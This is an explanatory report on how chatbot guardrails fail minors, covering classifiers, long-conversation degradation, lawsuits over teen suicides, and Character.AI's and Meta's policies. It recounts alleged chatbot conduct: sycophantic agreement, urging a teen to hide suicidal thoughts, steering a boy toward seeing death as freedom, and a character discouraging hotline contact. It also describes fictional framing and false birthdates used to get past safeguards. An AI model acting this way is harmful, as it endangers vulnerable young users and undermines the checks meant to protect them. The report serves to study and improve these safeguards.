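# Chatbot safety failures involving minors and self-harm, and the guardrail fixes that follow

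## How chatbot safeguards are layered, and the two kinds of failure

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language, and many can also make or alter pictures. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI) are general-purpose assistants. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Since 2024, families, reporters and governments have documented two kinds of failure involving minors. The first is text that encourages self-harm or sexualises a child user. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The second is images that sexualise children. CBS News reported in *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* that people had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of minors into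 sexualised ones.

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States, contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a local helpline elsewhere at findahelpline.com.

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful output, whether the developer trains it into the model or builds it around the model. A patch is a change the developer makes to a guardrail after release, in response to a discovered failure. Developers use several guardrails at once because each misses some harmful output. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards as a "stack of layered safeguards". A harmful reply that reaches a child has therefore usually got past more than one guardrail, and the developer has to choose which to patch.

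### How many young people use chatbots for advice or company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study it published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell which led to the other, or whether something else explained both.

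Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers younger children in the United States. It draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among children who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Of the chatbot users, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult, so complaints from parents will undercount such episodes.

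Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for emotional support vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of American 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Common Sense Media's 37% is equivalent to about 32% of all the children in its sample, but "discussing feelings or personal problems" is broader than seeking support, and the survey came half a year later. The share looks higher still in Europe, where nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 polled in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had used chatbots to discuss intimate or personal matters, according to Reuters (*Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*). Even at Pew's 12%, enough American teenagers have these conversations that a guardrail that rarely fails will still fail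 for some of them.

### Self-harm, suicidal thoughts and planning

Developers tend to treat "suicide and self-harm" as a single category of risk, but clinicians divide it more finely. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sets out the distinctions. Non-suicidal self-injury means hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve emotional pain. Passive suicidal thoughts are a wish to be dead with no intention of acting on it. Active suicidal thoughts are thoughts of killing oneself. The stages beyond these are planning, intent, preparation and an attempt.

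The differences matter because they call for different responses. Someone who self-injures may need other ways to cope with distress, while someone with suicidal thoughts may need a safety plan, which is a list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact, written with a helper. But people do not move along this range in order, and they can move towards crisis and back within one conversation. Clinicians also cannot predict who will act. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide in the next couple of years. The best predictor is past behaviour, which a chatbot usually has no record of.

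### One message through the layers

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to a general-purpose chatbot, "Everyone would be better off without me." The process described below combines what several developers have published about how their systems work, and no single product follows it exactly.

The first layer labels the account as adult or under 18, using a date of birth or a ticked box from sign-up and sometimes signs of age in how the person uses the service. The label determines which rules the later layers apply. A developer can check it through age verification, which requires evidence such as an identity document or a selfie, or through age prediction, which estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with that model, states that ChatGPT applies stricter rules to anyone whom OpenAI knows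 or predicts to be under 18. Claude.ai is for adults only. Anthropic has users affirm that they are 18 or over, flags for review those who mention being younger, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

This layer lets many children through. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports another Common Sense Media survey, in which 36% of American 9-year-olds had used one. If the 15-year-old entered a false year of birth and nothing corrects it, every later layer will treat the message as an adult's.

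Next, the software assembles the text the model will work from. It puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before the conversation. Anthropic publishes its system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. OpenAI also has a feature called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations, so the model can consider an alarming remark from last week when a user writes something ambiguous tonight. The system prompt doesn't block anything itself, and its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions.

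The message also goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores a prompt, a reply or an image for a kind of harm. Put simply, the teenager's message goes in, perhaps with the messages before it, and a number comes out, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system compares that number with a threshold, the score above which it blocks content or raises an alert. Below the threshold the message passes on as it was. What happens above it is the developer's choice:

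- Gemini, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe Google's policy, gives crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.
- Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis resources, and the conversation goes on.
- A system with routing passes the conversation from the default model to another one that the developer judges safer.

The example is hard for a classifier because the message contains no word for death or injury. Clinicians would still notice it, because feeling like a burden to others is one of the implicit signs of suicidal thinking that Saltz and Leibowicz list.

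The model then writes a reply. The guardrail at this stage is its safety training, which teaches it to refuse, redirect or answer with care. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. Its newer method, safe completion, teaches a model to answer the harmless part of a request and withhold the dangerous part. OpenAI also built new rules for under-18s into the later stages of GPT-6 Astra's training. When the system has labelled a user as a teenager, the model should avoid romantic roleplay, should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and should encourage the user to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person.

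Safety training makes a model more likely to respond safely but doesn't guarantee it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model of late 2025, on single messages that showed clear risk, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. Training can also encourage unsafe responses. Developers reward models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that is against their interest. A sycophantic reply to this teenager might agree that they are a burden, whereas a therapist would acknowledge their pain and gently question the belief.

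An output classifier checks the draft reply before the teenager can read it. The system again compares a score with a threshold, then either shows the reply or blocks it. OpenAI applies stronger protection at this layer for minors and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It has also said that some content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity.

Crisis referral may come from the model or from the software around it. Whether a helpline is shown, and which one, depends on signs of risk and the user's location. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give the referral in its reply. Anthropic also trains Claude to point people to human support, but adds a banner that is triggered by a classifier and draws on a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Such a banner can appear even when the model's own answer is poor, but not if the classifier misses the message.

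The last layer is human review, which few conversations reach. Automated systems pass on the conversations that look most serious, and trained reviewers judge whether the danger is real. If the user is a teenager on ChatGPT, OpenAI may then notify a parent. OpenAI (2025) describes these notices as rare and promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. The message in the example might well not reach human review, since it mentions no plan or intent.

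### What company tests measure, and how images differ

OpenAI calls the model's own conduct "model-level" and the protections around it "system-level". Its Production Benchmarks are sets of difficult conversations drawn from real use, scored by the share of outputs that break no safety policy. OpenAI runs them on the model without the system-level safeguards, so a low score can make the product look weaker than it is, and no score shows whether the classifiers work. Much red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find faults before others do, also tests the model without these safeguards. The GPT-6 Astra card includes such results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse.

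Image requests pass through many of the same layers, with an image model in place of the text model. The important difference is that the child who is harmed may never have used the chatbot. In nudification, for example, someone alters a photograph of a real person so that they appear undressed. Neither the age on the user's account nor a crisis banner protects a child in the photograph, so protection depends on refusing the request or blocking the finished image. The legal position also differs, because child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to produce or distribute under US federal law, and in many jurisdictions the term covers images made with AI.

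### What a patch costs at each layer

The cheapest patch is a new threshold. It is one number in a configuration file, and an engineer can change it in hours. OpenAI chose this remedy when its classifiers underestimated severity, although its account gives no dates for the work. (The times given here for this and other patches are rough estimates from the work involved, not figures from developers.)

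Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people at risk but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages come from people at risk, and that the classifier catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100 messages. With a lower threshold, it might catch 90 and wrongly flag 1%, or about 1,000. If a flag only brings up a banner offering help, reaching 20 more people is probably worth about 900 more false alarms. If it ends the conversation or alerts a parent, the same change could teach teenagers to hide what they feel. Developers can partly avoid this problem by setting a low threshold for the banner and a higher one for anything more drastic.

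Changing the system prompt is about as quick, since it is only text, but new wording can have side effects in unrelated conversations. Routing conversations to a safer model is also fairly quick if that model already exists. If a classifier does not recognise a kind of harm at all, changing its threshold will not help, and the developer has to collect and label examples and retrain it, which takes days or weeks. Human review can start with a few people, but its cost rises with every conversation they read.

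Retraining the main model takes weeks at least. The developer must decide what a good answer looks like, often with clinicians, then produce training examples, run the training and test the result. The tests have to cover old faults as well as the new one, because a change that improves one behaviour can damage another. To guard against regressions, which are drops in safety performance from one version to the next, OpenAI tries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on its new models. Retraining may be worth the effort for a message like the 15-year-old's, because the teenager needs a good reply from the model and a classifier can only flag or block.

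Withdrawing a feature works immediately and needs no model training. After families sued Character.AI, the company stopped letting teenagers hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters, Egypt Independent reported. Withdrawing a feature removes its harmless uses along with the harmful ones. It also relies on the account layer to identify minors, so a 15-year-old the system classifies as an adult keeps the feature.

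## Why protection against self-harm advice weakens in long conversations

Unlike the 15-year-old in the example above, who sent one message, Adam Raine exchanged thousands with ChatGPT over about seven months. The lawsuit over his death contains an unusually detailed account of how several guardrails performed during that time.

### The Raine case

Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* described the case as the first of its kind against the company. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which gives the fullest version of the family's account. Its claims about Raine's conversations with ChatGPT are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

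The Raines allege that their son began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history homework. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and dog died. He then told ChatGPT that knowing he could end his life calmed him, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts. By January 2025, the family says, it was discussing methods with him. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on the service. In the months after January, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, offered to draft a suicide note, and answered practical questions about his preparations a few hours before he died.

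The family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second number is hard to interpret because a chatbot's replies usually run longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide helpline may count as a mention. In response to the suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's account, as summarised by Fortune (2025), is that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The two accounts of the referrals are compatible, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between.

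Edelson PC also cites scores from OpenAI's moderation system, which scans messages and pictures with classifiers. The system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Even an alert threshold of 90% would have produced 23 alerts, giving a human reviewer ample reason to look.

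The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have stopped one and passed messages to reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI described a review team for users who were planning to harm other people. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and it had not yet introduced parental controls. If the family's figures are right, the classifiers detected much of the danger, and the larger failure was that the product did not respond to hundreds of flags.

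### OpenAI's admission

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. Without naming Raine, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had underestimated severity, and it gave no figures for either problem.

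Edelson PC, the law firm representing the Raines, found evidence that protection weakens in longer conversations in the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5. By the firm's reading, GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100% on safely handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the test was a conversation with several rounds. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from length.

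Even if protection stayed constant, long conversations would be riskier because they give a chatbot more chances to reply unsafely. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of risky messages safely, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is 18% over 20 such messages and 98% over 377, the number of messages OpenAI's system allegedly flagged in Raine's case. To show that protection weakens, researchers therefore have to find that unsafe replies become more frequent as a conversation goes on, not just that long conversations contain more of them than short ones.

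### What researchers have found over many turns

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, simulated users with a range of clinically motivated profiles talked to nine widely used chatbots, and the researchers tracked how risk changed from turn to turn. Risk was common and typically built up over several turns, so a test that scores a single reply would probably miss it. A language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed strongly with clinicians', and human annotators judged the conversations broadly realistic.

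This result is consistent with a real weakening of the guardrails, but it could also arise because simulated users may disclose more as the conversation goes on, which makes later messages harder to answer well. The study covers mental-health risk broadly, not only self-harm advice.

Test results depend a lot on how the tester builds the conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on 2,160 scenarios based on real cases, some of them suicides, producing 8,640 conversations that averaged about 18 exchanges each. The researchers generated the user's messages in advance, so every model received the same ones and the models can be compared fairly. But scripted messages can't change in response to a bad reply. If a chatbot agrees that a situation is hopeless, a real teenager may write something darker next, which this design can't capture. The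 researchers also ran the models without system prompts, so the results apply to the models and not to the finished products.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests chatbots with a simulated patient, run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that starts with everyday stress and moves step by step towards subjects where a chatbot is likely to overstep its role. Each conversation ends at the first breach or after 20 turns. This measures how long a chatbot goes without a breach, but can't show whether it would have recovered on the next turn or gone on to do worse.

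Even a 20-turn conversation is short compared with the Raine case, in which Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly came to exchange more than 650 messages a day. Research on the first 20 turns can show that risk builds up, but it provides much less evidence about what happens after several thousand.

### Training and tests built on short exchanges

A model has to generalise from the examples in its safety training to new prompts. If most of those examples consist of one alarming message and one careful reply, the training may carry over poorly when the same message arrives after 400 others, most of them about homework or music. Tests can also be weighted towards short exchanges. Anthropic's 98.6% figure for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was for single messages. A developer that tests only short exchanges won't discover the fault and so has no reason to train against it.

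The drop in GPT-4o's score supports the point about testing. The point about training is plausible and consistent with OpenAI's admission, but it remains an inference because developers rarely publish the length of the conversations they use in safety training.

The Raines also blame OpenAI's written rules. According to their law firm, Edelson PC, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers point out that Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. His condition was also getting worse over those months, so the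 timing can't establish that the rule change caused the increase.

A reasonable argument for the 2024 rule is that a flat refusal leaves a distressed person with no answer. But if a chatbot continues the conversation instead of refusing at the first mention of self-harm, its replies have to remain safe for as long as the user keeps writing.

### Classifiers that judge one message at a time

A classifier that scores each message separately cannot detect a trend across messages. The Raines allege that their son uploaded a photograph of his preparations on his last night, and that OpenAI's moderation system scored it 0% for self-harm risk. A picture that looks harmless by itself can mean something very different after months of messages about suicide.

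People in distress also tend to write indirectly. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, examines Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The study points out that users often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or ambiguous language, or reveal them gradually, and that fixed refusal rules may miss both. Ash therefore has a second guardrail, independent of the model, that works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of text, so the guardrail can recognise a message as similar to known risky ones even if they share no words. Ash's developer trained this guardrail on real use because invented examples tend to be more explicit than real messages.

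The obvious remedy is to score the whole conversation, but that takes more computing for every message and creates a new kind of false alarm. A user who mentioned suicide three weeks ago and now wants help with algebra may keep triggering the classifier. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes a compromise. A classifier checks each turn for early signs of escalation, and when it finds them, the system softens the reply before the user reads it.

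This mechanism needs the least speculation because a classifier can't use information it never receives, and the study of nine chatbots found that much of the risk builds up over a conversation. It is unknown how many real failures this mechanism accounts for, and in Raine's case hundreds of single messages allegedly did trigger flags.

### Earlier replies and sycophancy

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, which act as examples. If the last 50 replies treated a user's hopelessness as reasonable, another in the same tone is more likely than a sudden change to concern. Anthropic researchers demonstrated the general effect in 2024 with long artificial prompts. The more examples of compliance a prompt contained, the more often the model complied with the harmful request at the end. It is conjecture that this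 effect shaped ChatGPT's replies to Raine.

Edwards (2025) offers a more technical explanation in the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Models of this type compare every new fragment of text with every earlier one, so a conversation ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Edwards argues that consistent behaviour becomes harder to maintain as the number of comparisons grows. This part of the argument is weak, because extra computation doesn't by itself make a reply less safe.

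A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the system drops the oldest messages. If the user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one of those messages, the model can no longer take the disclosure into account. It is not publicly known whether this happened in Raine's case.

Sycophancy adds to the effect of the earlier replies. A user in deepening despair repeats the same bleak beliefs, and a sycophantic model will endorse them each time. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. In a statement that Edelson PC quotes, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

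OpenAI released that update on 25 April, two weeks after Raine died, so it can't have affected his conversations. His family claims that GPT-4o was sycophantic even before the update. They cite its response when Raine said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Raine let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything.

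The withdrawn update is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's tests and reach the public. It is less certain that sycophancy grows as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake suggests that it might, but that explanation is not experimental evidence.

### Fictional framing and separate chats

Chatbots have to be able to discuss suicide with novelists and with students writing essays about it. A request alone often doesn't reveal whether the stated purpose is genuine, and red-teamers have repeatedly found that how a request is framed affects whether a model complies. Edwards reports that the Raines allege in their lawsuit that a fictional framing was one way their son obtained harmful guidance.

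In a long conversation, a frame that the user sets up early can keep shaping the model's replies after the subject has become real. But the conversation also contains evidence that would expose the frame, such as earlier remarks about the user's own life, if the model or a classifier takes it into account. The effect of framing is well established in general, but its role in this case is alleged.

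Users also spread their conversations over many separate chats. GPT-4o had a memory feature, on by default, that saved personal details from one chat for use in later ones. It had allegedly recorded that Raine was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The family says the model still responded to each new request as if his intent were innocent. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make a disclosure of suicidal intent in one chat affect the model's answers in the next. Its later safety context feature addresses this gap.

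Edwards notes that a new chat, with memory switched off, can show a user how far the earlier exchanges had altered the chatbot's replies. A new chat removes the pattern set by earlier bad replies, but it also removes the warning signs. To keep only the warning signs, a developer has to store them separately from the rest of the conversation, which means keeping a record of users' most sensitive disclosures.

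### The Habib case, where the harm began without a request

Most of these mechanisms concern a chatbot that eventually gives an answer it should have withheld, but the lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib describes something different. Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his family's complaint among several filed in San Francisco on 14 October.

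Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Habib's family, says he had no history of mental health issues. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, the change came after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father says the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", ancient Greek for a life lived well, came up 32 times in three sessions.

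Those words are hard for a filter to catch because they also appear in any introduction to ethics. A sentence about accepting death calmly could come from a school textbook on the Stoics, so a self-harm classifier would probably give it a low score. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy, because a threshold low enough to catch Habib's conversations would also flag a lot of philosophy homework.

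Safety training has a similar gap. It teaches a model how to respond when a user asks for something dangerous or shows signs of distress, and at this stage Habib had allegedly done neither. The harmful ideas came from the chatbot. To catch them, a guardrail would have to examine the chatbot's replies over several weeks and detect that they were leading a 15-year-old towards believing he was better off dead.

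Teaching a classifier to do that is also difficult, because two careful reviewers labeling the examples could easily disagree about which message in such a series was the first harmful one. A rule for users under 18 might work better. For example, a developer could instruct the model not to argue to a teenager that life is not worth living, whatever philosopher it is discussing. This rule would work only if the system had identified the user as a teenager.

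According to the San Francisco Focal, the suit alleges that in late March 2026 Habib expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. The suit also alleges that on 22 April ChatGPT helped him set up social media posts that would go out once he was dead, after he had explained that this was their purpose.

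A classifier should catch messages like these, and safety training covers them directly. If the allegation is accurate, both failed seven months after OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations. But even a perfect response in late March would have come after weeks of the conversation that, his family believes, had already persuaded him.

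## Role-play characters, romantic talk and emotional dependence

ChatGPT allegedly became a confidant to Adam Raine and Mathias Habib over months of use, whereas companion chatbots take on that role from the first message. Their developers want them to stay convincing in the role for as long as the user keeps writing, and some of the guardrails described above conflict with that aim.

### How a companion chatbot works

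Many companion chatbots are ordinary language models with a persona prompt placed before the conversation. The prompt gives the character's background and personality, usually with some sample dialogue. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that training the model itself on a persona makes the character more faithful but takes much more data and computing. Character.AI relies on persona prompts, so anyone can create a character in minutes. Users have made more than 10 million of them, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the app. The developer of a general-purpose assistant writes its standing instructions, but on Character.AI any user can write part of them, and no company can read 10 million personas closely.

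The character also needs a memory. A common method is to store earlier conversations and facts from them, search these records whenever the user sends a message, and add the relevant passages to the model's input. If the user mentions an exam on Tuesday, the character can then ask on Thursday how it went.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a good reply. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a rival companion app, published an experiment in which it scored possible replies by how likely they were to keep the user talking and sent the ones that scored well. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%. The experiment doesn't show how Character.AI trained its model, but Character.AI also tried to bring users back by sending them emails written as if from characters they had not yet met.

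A lonely person may find such a character easier company than other people, since it is always available and the user owes it nothing in return. Deng and colleagues had 102 adults chat with characters for a week and then stop for a week. Participants who already struggled with depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt better while chatting, but some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. If teenagers react the same way, the low mood after they stop chatting gives them a reason to start again.

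### Why characters don't break off to offer help

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how closely models keep to a written role, contains a clear example of the conflict between staying in character and protecting the player. One of its sample roles is an undead king in a fantasy game. To follow the role fully, the model must treat the game world as real and reinterpret any question about the game to fit the story. Even briefly admitting that it is a game counts as a partial failure. Another rule requires the model to calm things down immediately if the player uses a safeword, says they are under 18 or shows real distress.

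When a player in a role-play writes, "I don't want to be alive any more," the chatbot has to judge whether the player is speaking in character or about themselves. It should stay in character in the first case and stop the story in the second. Training that rewards immersion makes it more likely to continue the story. That is the more serious mistake when the player means it, because it may leave a suicidal child talking to a chatbot that is playing a villain, while an unnecessary interruption annoys a player.

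Romantic characters make this harder. When a user says they ought to stop talking, a chatbot that is faithful to the role of a devoted partner would plead with them to stay, even though that is bad for a 14-year-old who is still up at two in the morning.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested several chatbots acting as therapists in conversations with simulated patients. A Character.AI persona assessed patients for risk significantly less often than versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with specialised prompts, although all of them responded in much the same way once they had identified a crisis. ChatGPT without the specialised prompt also made fewer assessments than ChatGPT with it, so the gap isn't unique to role-play apps. In one conversation, the chatbot took up the patient's dark metaphors to seem helpful and eventually confirmed the patient's belief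 that they were worthless. The simulated patient then died by suicide.

### The deaths of Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer III

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued Character.AI in September 2025. They allege that she repeatedly told a character called Hero about her suicidal thoughts, and that the character kept chatting without directing her to help. They also allege that other characters drew her into sexual conversations.

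Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had backed the company. Harrison Dupré recounts the case, the first of its kind, in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Garcia alleged that months of intimate conversations with characters amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and caused her son's breakdown and death.

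Setzer was most attached to a character based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he died minutes after his last exchange with a character. His mother alleges that in that exchange he said he could come home to the character, and that it urged him to do so. This would be ordinary dialogue between lovers in a story, and a filter that searches for words about death would miss it.

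Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide in early 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). No jury has ruled on either family's claims.

### Character.AI's patches, from a pop-up to a ban

Character.AI's terms of service had prohibited the promotion of suicide since at least October 2023, according to Futurism, a technology news site. In the week of Garcia's lawsuit, the company announced its first patch, a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm or suicide. This was a sensible way around the conflict described above, because the software, rather than the model, interrupted the story. But the pop-up depended on particular phrases, and users could return to the character after closing it.

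Futurism's reporters searched the app that same week and found many characters devoted to suicide. Some were described in their profiles as skilled in suicide prevention, yet romanticised suicide in role-play. When the reporters told one character that they wanted help from other people, it acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline, so a pop-up can do little for a user who trusts such a character.

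Character.AI released a second round of patches in December 2024, just after two Texas families sued over harm to children aged 11 and 17. The families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid "sensitive or suggestive content". The company also began notifying users who had spent an hour on the app.

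In March 2025 the company added weekly emails that showed parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The emails were meant for parents who didn't know their child used it. But the teenager had to invite the parent, so a child who wanted to hide a relationship could avoid the emails by not sending the invitation. The emails also left out what the characters had written.

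Later that year, a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, talked to a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The reporter, an adult, said she was a child, and the character continued to flirt. It had already had more than 3,000 conversations, Nolan reports, and Character.AI later removed it. If the reporter was using an adult account, she was not talking to the teenagers' model, and telling the character she was a child did not switch on the protections for children.

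On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. The ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and use Stories, in which they choose a scenario and the characters act it out.

The unusual reason the company gave was that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Each earlier patch had tried to remove bad messages or alert someone to them, but a teenager can come to depend on a character that never writes anything a filter should block. A few months earlier, according to Futurism, the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told Wired that the app was clearly entertainment and that users would never go deep into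 a conversation believing the character was their actual companion.

### How the ban has held up in 2026

Kentucky sued six weeks after the ban took effect. Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth, and that Stories let minors set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence. If he is right about Stories, the ban on open-ended chat still left minors with access to some of the content that the teenagers' model was supposed to prevent.

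The claim about birthdates has some support from Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, which says users enter their own date of birth for the age check and can easily fake it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also describes enforcement as weak, though its evidence that children still get in is anecdotal. Character.AI had promised a new system for estimating age along with the ban. A later section discusses how well such systems work.

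Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). By then it held data on more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The 2.1 million may include minors who kept an account for Stories or abandoned one without deleting it, so it doesn't measure how many children evaded the ban. Children who evaded it with a false birthdate would be counted as adults.

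The same problem affects the sale of the company. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to it, partly because children's chats would pass to the buyer. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. That month, Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18s' accounts or data would go to the winning bidder, an entity called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. But the company can only hold back the accounts it knows to be children's. If a 14-year-old had claimed to be 20, their conversations would go to the buyer along with the adults' chats.

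### Meta's written rules

Character.AI's products broke the company's own terms, but at Meta, which offers AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, the rules themselves were at fault. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document containing Meta's standards for staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and remarks on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing sexual acts to a child in role-play.

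The attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to Meta and other chatbot companies later that month. They objected that Meta had approved flirting and romantic role-play with children as young as eight, according to eWeek's *US State Officials Issue AI Giants Ultimatum over Teen Deaths*. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

A contractor following the old rule would label an affectionate message from a chatbot to a 13-year-old "acceptable". A model trained on that label learns to write such messages, a classifier trained on it learns to let them through, and a safety test based on the same rule counts them as passes. A chatbot can therefore court a child even when the model, classifier and test all work as intended.

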